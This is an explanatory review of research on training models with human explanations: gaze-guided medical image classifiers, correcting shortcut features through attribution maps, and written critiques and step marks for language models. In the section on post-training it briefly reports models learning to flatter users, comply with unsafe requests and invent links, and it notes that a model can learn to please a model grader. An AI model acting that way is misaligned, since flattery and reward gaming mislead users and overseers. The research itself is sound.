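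*Enhancing colorectal polyp classification using gaze-based attention networks* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used gaze as a target for the attribution map, with squared error as the explanation loss. A tracker recorded one endoscopist's gaze during the sorting of 585 images of bowel polyps from 87 patients into three types. The test set had 115 images.

The best network improved from 86.1% to 87.0% by classifying one more image correctly. Across the six networks tested, the average gain was three images, and one network got two fewer right. For another network, the paper gives two different label-only accuracies, 80.9% and 86.1%. The gain is seven images with the first figure and one with the second.

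Guo and colleagues did not compare gaze with shuffled heatmaps, a fixed spot in the centre of the image or a drawn outline of the polyp. With gains this small, they would also need a much larger test set to distinguish the effect of gaze from the effects of these alternatives.

Lee, Jing and colleagues' model, GazeX, is much larger, with 2 billion parameters. It starts from Qwen2-VL, a general model for images and text, and learns from 2,442 REFLACX recordings. For each abnormality that the radiologist mentioned, the program groups the fixations from the previous 2.5 seconds into clusters. The model learns to predict where the clusters are, to follow them in order and to restore the order of shuffled sequences. It then trains on ordinary tasks such as writing reports, and it needs no gaze data when in use.

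The clearest comparison is of where the models attend. The positions GazeX predicted for each finding correlated with the radiologists' gaze at about 0.63, both horizontally and vertically. For a version of Qwen2-VL that had learned only from boxes around the gaze clusters, the correlations were 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically. GazeX's higher correlations are a gain in plausibility, but they don't show that its diagnoses are better.

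GazeX missed 27% of the findings that most of the radiologists had reported, while the radiologists missed 20% on average. Removing any one of the three gaze tasks made GazeX's reports less accurate. But the researchers did not test replacing the gaze with other patients' gaze or with the usual location of each finding. The same training tasks might work with regions from a textbook, because the tasks also teach the model to connect written findings with parts of the chest.

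### A test with eight readers

GazeRIB is the most systematic of these studies. Five radiologists and three doctors training to be radiologists read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times each. Each reading produced a different blacked-out copy of the X-ray, which gave Kittisut and colleagues 5,685 usable copies. The task was to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe).

The researchers took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it on the blacked-out copies. They then froze everything except the final classifier, which they trained from scratch on the 80 original films. They tested the network on whole films from 1,366 other patients at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and then on two outside datasets, where the task was to separate normal films from abnormal ones.

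They used seven networks and ten random seeds, with the same labels and data splits throughout. F1 in the table is the average over the four grades.

| Gaze used in training | F1, Emory | AUC, Emory | AUC, COVID-19 challenge films | AUC, MIMIC films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 0.647 | 0.688 | 0.674 |
| One reader (average of eight) | 33.0 | 0.663 | 0.688 | 0.660 |
| Three residents | 37.0 | 0.694 | 0.707 | 0.670 |
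| Five radiologists | 36.5 | 0.690 | 0.708 | 0.665 |
| Four radiologists and one resident | 36.5 | 0.688 | 0.712 | 0.669 |
| All eight readers | 38.6 | 0.706 | 0.730 | 0.682 |

At Emory, every group of readers significantly improved F1 over the baseline, by 5.3 to 7.5 points, but no single reader did. With all eight readers, F1 rose by 8 to 15 points for the five convolutional networks. Of the two transformers, Swin's F1 did not change and ViT's fell from 24.5 to 17.1.

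The main weakness is the baseline. Kittisut and colleagues trained only its final classifier, on the 80 original films, and left the rest of the network as pretrained on everyday photographs. For every model with gaze, they retrained the whole network on X-rays. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of gaze from the effect of this extra training. They chose the limited baseline because retraining a whole network on 80 images risks overfitting.

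Comparing one reader with several avoids this problem, because the researchers retrained the whole network for all of those models. But more readers also meant more training images. One reader supplied about 700 blacked-out copies, three residents supplied 2,120 and all eight readers supplied 5,685. The researchers point out that the five radiologists supplied 68% more copies than the three residents and produced a slightly smaller gain, so the number of copies can't fully explain the gains. However, most of the improvement came between 700 and 2,120 copies, a range that the comparison of radiologists with residents doesn't cover.

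The study also did not test shuffled or generic masks, which are among the most important controls. Hiding different parts of an image each time makes it harder for a network to memorise 80 X-rays, and this could help even if the visible parts were chosen at random. A fair test would retrain the whole network on the same X-rays with each mask moved to another patient's image, or with a standard lung shape in place of the gaze mask. Random highlights also helped in the film-review experiments, so this is a realistic alternative explanation for the reported gain.

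The tests on outside datasets have the same weak baseline. Gaze data from every group of readers raised AUC on the COVID-19 challenge films, by 0.019 to 0.042. No group's data made a significant difference on the MIMIC films, where training on a single reader's gaze lowered the average AUC. The radiologist whose gaze produced the largest F1 gain at Emory produced the lowest AUC of the eight on both outside datasets, so a hospital could not safely choose a reader by testing on its own films.

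Showing AI output beside the X-ray also affected where people looked. Four of the nine readings included output from an earlier AI model, and the masks from those readings kept about 10% of the image visible, compared with 21% for readings without AI. The researchers removed the AI output from the training images, but this could not undo its effect on the gaze data.

Collecting explanations this way also took a lot of expert work. The eight experts' readings of 80 films would have been enough to label thousands of different films once each. The experiment used roughly 580 other labelled X-rays just to decide when to stop training, about seven times as many as it trained on.

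## What happens when people inspect a model's explanations and correct them?

Most people in the studies so far explained their labels without knowing what the model had learned. Explanations can also come later, as corrections. The model predicts a label and outputs an explanation, usually an attribution map. A person marks what is wrong with the map, the model trains on the correction, and the cycle repeats. For example, a person could strike out "edu" in the newsgroup classifier's explanation.

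The main advantage is that people correct only what the model gets wrong. A radiologist who annotates in advance has to draw boxes even on films where the model would have looked in the right place. With corrections, she can leave those films unmarked, and on the others she only has to cross out what is irrelevant, such as a metal marker. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, point out that this is usually easier than marking what is relevant. But she still has to check the maps of where the model looked to find the bad ones, and she can correct a shortcut only if the map shows it and she recognises it.

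### How CAIPI uses a correction

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced a method called CAIPI that works with any kind of classifier. It starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. In each round, the program picks an example, often the one the model is least sure about. It shows a person the predicted label and the parts of the input that mattered most according to LIME, the method that tests a model on many altered copies of an input. What happens next depends on the person's verdict:

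- If the label and the reasons are both right, the person does nothing more.
- If the label is wrong, the person supplies the right one. CAIPI doesn't ask about the reasons.
- If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the person marks the parts that the model shouldn't have used.

For each marked part, CAIPI makes several copies of the example, keeping the label but changing that part. If a person marks three words and CAIPI makes five copies for each word, the training set gains 15 examples. The model then trains again on the larger set.

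In the two-input model, a person would mark x₂, and x₂ would be set to 2 or −2 at random in the copies. The shortcut then gives the wrong label in about half of the copies, so the model has to rely on x₁ to classify them correctly. Teso and Kersting also allow the new value to come from another example of the same class, but that would fail here because x₂ has the same value throughout each class.

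They tested the copies on small pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading grey square that Ross and colleagues had added to digits. Accuracy was 48% with labels alone, 82% with one copy per training image and 85% with three or five. Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty also reached 85%.

These corrections came from a program, not a person. It knew where the squares were and corrected every training image perfectly. A person would have had to correct tens of thousands of images by hand, although anyone who had noticed the squares could have given a single instruction to randomise them.

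Corrections also work only if the model can use them. On the 25-pixel images, where either of two rules gives the right answer, simulated corrections had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which could keep using both rules at once. But a version that favours using few features shifted clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections supported that rule.

Asking people about the examples the model is least certain of may also be a poor way to find shortcuts. A model that relies on a hospital marker is likely to be confident whenever the marker is present, so the program would rarely ask anyone about those films.

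### One correction from a plant biologist

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test on a real shortcut. The researchers took 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with the disease Cercospora leaf spot. They used a hyperspectral camera, which records many separate wavelengths of light. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient gel.

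A network trained on these images was 99% accurate, which seemed too good for such a difficult task. Its attribution maps showed that for infected leaves it relied mostly on the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones, so the network could use it to tell them apart.

A plant physiologist examined the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. So the researchers made a mask of the leaf for every image and retrained the network with a gradient penalty on the background at its last convolutional layer. They call the interaction simulated because the physiologist did not correct the maps one at a time.

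All the test images contained the shortcut, so the researchers replaced their backgrounds with a uniform filler. The table shows the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves; random guessing would score 50%.

| Test images | Labels only | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, filled with the average background | 81% | 87% |
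| Hyperspectral, filled with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

The correction lowered accuracy by 4 points where the agar still revealed the answer and raised it by 6 or 32 points where it didn't. The gain depends so much on the filler that neither figure is a good estimate of how the network would do on leaves photographed elsewhere. The correction didn't stop the colour network from using the background at any value of λ the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 1,000. They suggest that healthy and infected tissue differ most at wavelengths that an ordinary colour image doesn't record.

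The correction took little human effort, since one expert made a single judgement that applied to every image because the leaf was easy to separate from the agar. The researchers could have used the same masks to paint over the agar in the training images, but they compared the accuracy of the corrected network only with that of the uncorrected one. They argue that correction has an advantage over such editing because the user can first explore what the model has learned and doesn't need to know the right reasons beforehand.

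Schramowski and colleagues also trained a network on everyday photographs in which some pictures of horses had a source tag in the corner. After a correction, the map no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag probably still helped identify horses.

### How good do corrections have to be?

Friedrich and colleagues compared six ways of using corrections, all with simulated annotators, on the clothing pictures with grey squares. They tried masks that covered the whole square, masks that covered part of it, and arbitrary masks unrelated to it. Accuracy was 58.3% with labels alone and 89.1% for a model trained and tested on pictures without squares. The table shows the change from 58.3%, in percentage points.

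| Method | Whole square | Part of the square | Arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the Right Reasons | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Same penalty on Grad-CAM maps | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Same penalty on influence functions | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| Reward for using the right region | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Altered copies, as in CAIPI | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

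The last column shows results with arbitrary masks, which contain no useful information. Many studies of masks and gaze lack this control. Right for the Right Reasons gained almost nothing from arbitrary masks, so its improvement came from the content of the corrections. CDEP got two-thirds of its gain from them, and nearly all of its gain (17.8 of 18.2 points) on handwritten digits with the same kind of squares. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that it is hard to trust that CDEP's gains are a response to feedback.

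Altered copies worked well only when the correction was complete. If a person marks half of the square, the other half stays in every copy and still reveals the class. This matters in practice because people often mark things roughly. The reward method did better with partial masks than with complete ones, which is hard to explain and may be due to its settings.

The simulated annotator marked every training image in these comparisons, but Right for the Right Reasons needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, while altered copies needed many more. Most of the methods could also repair a network that had already trained for 50 rounds with the shortcut, so developers can wait to collect corrections until they find a problem.

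The results were worse when the shortcut occurred naturally in the data. On skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches, none of the six methods improved on the 88.4% accuracy of training with labels alone, and one lowered it to 80.3%. Earlier researchers had penalised reliance on these patches without inspecting any maps.

### What real annotators do

Unlike simulated annotators, people can get bored, misread a map or give careless feedback. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked 36 people recruited online to teach a model to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as occupation, age and marital status. Twelve participants gave only labels, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five most influential features. Each person answered 20 questions for a model that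 had just started learning and 20 for one that had already learned from about 200 labels.

The participants who saw the bar charts could comment on them. They wrote 258 comments in 480 opportunities, but about 45% of the comments had too little detail to use. In these, participants often wrote only that they agreed or disagreed with the model. That leaves about 142 usable comments, or about three for every ten predictions.

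CAIPI also can't process most of the usable comments. In 81 of them, people wanted to adjust how much a feature counted, as in "Too much weight put into being married". Only 28 asked to remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect, and CAIPI can use just the removals. So at most 6% of the predictions produced a correction CAIPI could have learned from. An interface that asked people to cross out irrelevant features would probably collect more, but people seem to think about how much a feature should count at least as often as whether to include it.

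The model learned only from people's labels, not their comments, so its accuracy shows only whether seeing explanations helped people label better. Explanations did not help, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. The new model ended at 67.0% with labels alone, 64.2% with predictions shown and 64.0% with explanations, and the more experienced model ended at 80% to 81% in every group.

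This average conceals opposite effects, because explanations improved the labels of people who had done well in a practice round but worsened those of people who had done badly, who accepted more of the model's wrong predictions. The groups were small, but a persuasive explanation could plausibly mislead the people least able to check it. Participants who disliked effortful thinking were also less satisfied when they had to read explanations.

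Ratings may take less effort to collect than comments. For both models, participants rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones.

### Can people spot a shortcut that nobody told them about?

People who know the rule for a task easily notice when a model's explanations don't match it. Teso and Kersting told 17 students the rule for classifying tiny black-and-white images and then showed them a model learning the task. Without explanations, 35% believed that the model had learned the rule. When the model's explanations highlighted pixels that matched the rule, this rose to 65%, and when the pixels didn't match, it fell to 12%, although the predictions were the same in all three cases. In a larger version with 106 people, Schramowski and colleagues found that when the highlighted pixels were wrong, trust didn't rise significantly even as accuracy reached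 100%.

Real shortcuts are harder to detect because the inspector has no rule to compare with the map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some classifiers were sound, and others relied on a shortcut the researchers had planted. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts.

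Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad is an attribution map averaged over noisy copies of the image. TCAV scores how much a named concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction. The third shows the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
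|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating only to the middle of the scale. People rejected it only when they had both a warning and TCAV scores, and TCAV can't test for concepts that no one has thought to name. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports similar uncertainty about a model that used backgrounds to tell birds from dogs. The median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the kind of map, and some people still recommended the model.

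Correcting a model is harder than doubting it, because the person has to identify the feature at fault. Attribution maps can highlight the wrong one. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, some of which had a hospital tag. They compared each model's attribution maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that didn't. A person using these maps could easily try to correct a model for relying on the tag when it didn't.

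Some shortcuts are hard to see in explanation maps. When researchers planted a blurred background as a shortcut, none of the methods revealed it clearly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Some evidence suggests that correcting a model's explanations and inspecting them again can uncover new shortcuts. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised a network for relying on the coloured patches in skin photographs, the new maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut the researchers had not known about. But they were experts who examined many maps, and their discovery also suggests that a network may replace one shortcut with another when someone corrects it.

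### Correcting concepts in language models

The plant physiologist's judgement could cover 2,410 images because a mask could separate leaf from background, but no mask can separate flattery or an overconfident tone from the rest of a text. Researchers can instead correct the concept inside the network. They can often find a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept, and how far the activations point in that direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

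Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a concept from the activations while a language model trains. If h is the list of activations and v is the concept's direction, with length 1, the program replaces h with

h − (h · v)v

where h · v is the strength of the concept. Later layers receive the activations without that component, so training can't teach them to depend on it. In the two-input model, this is like setting x₂ to zero throughout training. The weight w₂ never moves from zero, so x₂ has no effect when it returns in normal use. One judgement covers every training example, and there is no λ to choose. But if the network also represents the concept in other directions, it can still learn the shortcut from those.

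A person still has to know which concept to remove. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) searched for candidates in preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better answer marked. A model trained on these pairs may learn any difference between the chosen and rejected answers, including accidental ones such as more bold text.

The program uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features. It groups related features, calculates which groups are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and lists the largest differences with a short description of each. A user reads the list and picks what the model should not learn, so they don't have to think of the shortcut beforehand, which TCAV requires.

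The list predicted the effects of training well. Its predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the model's answers changed for features measured across the whole dataset, and 58% for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt. The search showed that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, taught models to comply with unsafe requests and to flatter people who asked about speculative physics.

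Bhalla and colleagues tested several ways to act on the user's choice. The most successful overall was to change the reward that training maximises:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward for an answer and s is the strength of the unwanted concept in it. Suppose the chosen answer has a reward of 1 and the rejected answer 0.6, and the only relevant difference is bold text, which has a strength of 0.8 in the chosen answer and 0 in the rejected one. With λ = 0.5, both rewards become 0.6, so the model gets no extra reward for using bold text.

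On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this change fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The models also kept much of the accuracy they had gained on general benchmarks from preference training. In a separate test on formatting, changing the reward or removing the relevant words from the training data brought formatting back towards its earlier level, usually with little loss of accuracy. But corrections aimed at one style, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as tables and emoji.

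Narrower corrections mostly failed. The researchers targeted four kinds of behaviour that appeared only with certain prompts, including the flattery about physics. Only one, inventing web links on sensitive topics, fell by a statistically significant amount. When they increased λ to reduce flattery in general, flattery fell roughly to its level before preference training but no further, while benchmark accuracy got worse.

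In these experiments, the corrections improved the models' behaviour but left accuracy roughly the same. They could take very little human effort, since a single choice applies to the whole dataset. But the researchers browsed the lists and chose the targets themselves, so their results don't show whether other users would notice the same problems or how long it would take them.

Some corrections need no further training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model whose training ties its internal features to concepts that people can understand. A user can trace a passage to the concepts and training data behind it, then strengthen or weaken a concept directly. The model performs about as well as open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Adjusting a concept this way doesn't change the model's weights, so the correction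 works only while the adjustment is on.

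## Do human-written explanations still help language models that can write their own?

People can also explain their judgements to a language model in ordinary sentences. But language models can now write their own explanations at very little cost, so a human explanation has to help more than both a model-written one and labels alone.

Human feedback that goes beyond a label or a score enters the training of language models in four main ways:

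- Reasons for labels. An annotator gives the answer and a sentence on why it is right. The model usually learns to write the reason as well as the answer.
- Marks on steps. A person reads a model's solution to a problem and marks each step right or wrong. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these marks. Its scores then pick out good solutions or serve as rewards in further training.
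- Reasons for preferences. A person says which of two answers is better and why. The choice trains a reward model. The reason can become separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, or text that the reward model learns to write before it gives a score.
- Critiques. A person describes what is wrong with an answer, and someone may then rewrite it. Models can learn from this to criticise answers, to revise them, or to give the better answer at the first attempt.

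### Reasons attached to labels

Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI in 2018. It adds written reasons to SNLI, a 2015 dataset of about half a million sentence pairs.

Hartmann and Sonntag describe several ways to train on such reasons. One network can learn both to predict the label and to write the reason. The two tasks share most of the network's weights, so learning to write reasons may improve the labels. Alternatively, one model writes a reason and another predicts the label from that reason alone. A program can also turn a reason into a rule and apply it to unlabelled text. For instance, "the plot is dull" could become a rule that labels a review negative if "dull" appears near "plot". One reason can then provide labels for many reviews, though some of the labels will be wrong.

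Hase and Bansal's condition from 2021, that explanations must tell the model something it couldn't easily learn without them, gets harder to meet as models improve. Language models can already do better than people on popular datasets of sentence pairs, as Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*

The researchers compared human and model-written explanations on the same 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims that medical experts had checked against the evidence. Four language models each wrote two sets of explanations. The researchers added explanations to the input of small classifiers such as BERT in both training and testing, but gave them to larger language models only in the prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation. For model-written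 explanations, it shows the result for the best of the eight sets.

| Classifier | Explanations | Sentence pairs | Health claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained | Human | +29.0 | +2.8 |
| Small, trained | Model-written | +19.4 | +7.0 |
| Large, prompted | Human | +15.5 | −9.0 |
| Large, prompted | Model-written | −7.1 | +5.2 |

Human explanations were clearly better than model-written ones for sentence pairs and worse for health claims. But the researchers had told the models not to hint at the label, whereas human explanations in e-SNLI often reveal it, as in their example that a person who is standing cannot be sitting. The human explanations of the health claims are summaries of the evidence, which a language model can also write well. Because the classifiers read an explanation of every test case, the results don't show whether training on human explanations helps a model that later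 has to work without them.

Human and model-written explanations also differ in specificity and variety. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) compares explanations of how a picture could fit an unlikely outcome, with specificity rated from 1 to 5. Human explanations averaged 2.29, model-written ones 3.46, and human ones revised by GPT-4o 3.63. The human explanations were more varied, though. More specific explanations don't necessarily make better training data, but these results suggest that a person could supply the idea and leave the writing to a model.

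When people disagree about the label, models can also write the explanations while people still supply the judgements. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) reports that a few human explanations help a language model estimate how people's answers to a sentence pair will divide. In *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), explanations that models wrote for labels people had chosen helped about as much.

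### Human marks on each step

Mathematics provides the clearest tests of step-by-step feedback because a program can check the final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with human-written solutions. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model either on those solutions or on its own solutions that reached the right answer.

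The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The simplest way to choose among them was to take the most common answer, and the other was to weight the votes with a reward model trained on either final answers or human marks on steps. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with at least one faulty step.

| Solutions used in training | Reward model | Wrong final answer | Right answer, faulty step |
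|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Model's own | Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human | Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human | Human step marks | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Human solutions reduced wrong answers by only 1 to 2 points but made the reasoning much sounder. For example, a model trained on its own solutions correctly found that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but one of its steps was "there are 2 days in a day".

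The step marks added little to this. Annotators looked for the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 marks. Training the reward model on these marks produced about nine more correct answers on the 1,319 test questions. Faulty steps fell from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference of about two of the 200 solutions that people checked for each model, and the checkers often disagreed.

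The reward model trained only on final answers made predictions that matched human marks for individual steps 85% of the time and the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad reasoning in other fields more often leads to a result that looks good.

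Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many marks as Uesato and colleagues. They also used a stronger model, GPT-4, and a much harder dataset, MATH. To make each mark more informative, they mostly showed annotators solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions at random required about 2.6 times as much data as choosing them this way.

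The reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with five steps, each 95% likely to be right, scores 0.77. If one of those steps drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.16. By choosing the highest-scoring solution to each problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems.

Another test used 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training. Choosing among 100 solutions with the reward model trained on individual steps gave 72.9% accuracy. A reward model trained on final answers gave 63.8%, even though it had learned from about ten times as many solutions. That was only slightly better than taking the most common answer, which gave 61.3%.

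Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, training every reward model on the same solutions. Step marks beat final-answer marks at every dataset size. But human marking would have been too expensive for this experiment, so the marks came from the large reward model, which had learned from human marks.

They argue that the two studies don't really conflict. In their small-scale results, a little step marking gives similar accuracy to a lot of final-answer marking, as Uesato and colleagues found, but step marking is better when there is much more of it. This fits the credit-assignment argument. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so a model learns little from being told that its answer is wrong and much more from being shown where the first mistake is.

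### What replaced much of this labour

In mathematics, checking final answers costs almost nothing, so paying people to mark each step is worthwhile only if it adds a lot. Researchers have also found several ways to get the benefits of human reasoning without paying people to supply it.

A model can learn from its own successful reasoning. In a comparison by Uesato and colleagues, a model that started with only five worked examples wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Its wrong answers fell from 41.5% to 23.5%, close to the 22.3% it had when trained on more than 7,000 human solutions instead.

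The model's reasoning was still worse, but changing how it chose solutions closed most of the gap, giving it almost all of the benefit of human reasoning from five examples and an answer key. It trained on the solutions scored highest by a reward model that had itself been trained on final answers, and it used the same kind of reward model at test time. This left 13.8% of its answers wrong and a faulty step in 5.5% of its right answers. Training on human solutions, with the same kind of reward model, had left 14.8% of answers wrong and a faulty step in 4.4% of right ones.

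A program can also produce the step marks, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) and several other works. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that many methods continue a solution from a given step many times and count how often the continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after the second step but none do after the third, the third step is probably wrong. These marks are noisy because a model can recover from a mistake or fail after a correct but difficult step. They also depend on a known final answer, so they can't replace people when the final answer can't be checked.

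Much current training rewards correct final answers without grading the individual steps. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. This works poorly when the model almost never succeeds. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Written feedback could help by explaining what went wrong in a failed attempt.

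### Critiques from a larger model

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model critiqued each failed attempt by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then tried again. The critiques were available only in training, so the Llama model had to improve its first attempts.

Just putting the critiques in the prompt for the second attempt didn't achieve this on most tasks. The learner got better at using critiques but was often no better without them. So the researchers developed two methods that make it learn from critiques more directly.

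The first trains the learner to give its improved second answer in response to the original question. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, for an average reward of 0.25, and all four second attempts are right. Each second attempt then scores 0.75 above the first-attempt average, so training strongly favours it. If training compared the second attempts only with each other, their scores would all equal the average, and the learner would get no benefit from them.

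The other method trains the learner to predict the critique, in addition to the usual reward for right answers. The table shows results on first attempts, without critiques.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Second answer as target | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
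| MATH problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Short stories (score out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were largest on the puzzles, which the learner could hardly solve at first. Song and colleagues also note that the training and test problems were more alike for the puzzles than for mathematics.

The content of the critiques mattered. Replacing each critique with a message that the answer was correct or incorrect made the method that trains on second answers do worse on both tasks used for this comparison. But the critic was nearly 30 times as large as the learner, so some of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from a stronger model. No human wrote any of the critiques. Having people write them would be hard because the learner produces new attempts throughout training, and each failure needs its own critique.

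*More Than a Score* (2026) describes other ways to train on written feedback, such as using critiques to build artificial preference data. These methods can reuse a fixed set of critiques, which makes human feedback more practical.

### Critiques and edits from 7,000 people

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, describes a large collection of human critiques. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries judged language models' answers to real users' questions. Three to five people assessed the answers to each question, writing 50 to 250 words about each answer. They could look up facts but not use language models. Annotators for science and coding needed relevant qualifications. Other annotators then rewrote some answers to follow the critiques. After cleaning, the dataset contained critiques of 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461.

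One model learned from this data to write critiques, and another learned to edit. In use, a third model drafts an answer, the first critiques it, and the second revises it. The table shows scores on two automatic benchmarks, Arena Hard, which has hard questions, and AlpacaEval, which has easy ones. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model, wrote all the drafts.

| System | Hard questions | Easy questions |
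|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Trained critic and trained editor | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Trained editor without critiques | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Nemotron criticises and edits its own draft | 84.6 | 64.6 |
| Trained critic, Nemotron edits | 85.4 | 66.2 |

The trained editor scored 1.9 points higher with critiques than without them on hard questions, but 3 points lower on easy ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps mainly when a question is difficult enough to need specific advice.

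The last two rows show what the human data added to a model that could already write critiques. Nemotron did the editing in both, so only the critic differed. With the critic trained on human critiques, scores were 0.8 points higher on hard questions and 1.6 points higher on easy ones, but slightly lower on a third benchmark (8.94 out of 10, against 9.11). The scores on hard questions have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the human critiques had no clear advantage in this comparison.

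Using more drafts and critiques helped more. With eight drafts and up to 16 useful critiques of each, the system scored 91.0 on hard questions. Choosing the best of 16 drafts without critiques, which takes about as much computing, scored 88.5.

The researchers also trained Nemotron on answers from the full system, to answer well without a critic or editor. Its score rose from 85.0 to 88.4 on hard questions and from 57.6 to 61.3 on easy ones. This gain came from feedback used only in training, although a separate reward model had also helped choose the answers.

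People compared the full system with Nemotron alone on 44 questions. They preferred the full system on 16 and Nemotron on 7, and rated the two about the same on the other 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time.

The evidence on reasons for preferences is weaker. Wang and colleagues argue that a plain preference, or a score for a fixed quality such as accuracy, leaves out too much. A low accuracy score on an answer of thousands of words doesn't help a model find the mistake. They cite research in which critiques from a specially trained model improved preference prediction more than critiques from a general-purpose model did.

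They also built preference pairs in which the reason for the choice was clear, because the better edit followed the critiques and the worse one followed the editor's own opinion or left the draft unchanged. Before training on these pairs, the editing model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, and afterwards it stopped doing so. Its score on hard questions rose by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. They didn't test how much a written reason adds to an ordinary human preference.

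### Where human reasons may still be worth buying

Using final answers instead of human explanations saves much work only when a program can check the answers. People who judge whether a long argument is correct have to look for its first mistake anyway. Lightman and colleagues point out that marking the steps up to that mistake therefore adds little work.

Creative writing has no checkable answer. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, story scores rose a lot, but language models wrote the critiques and gave the scores. The result shows that a model can learn to write stories that another model scores highly. Human feedback is needed to find out whether readers like the stories more.

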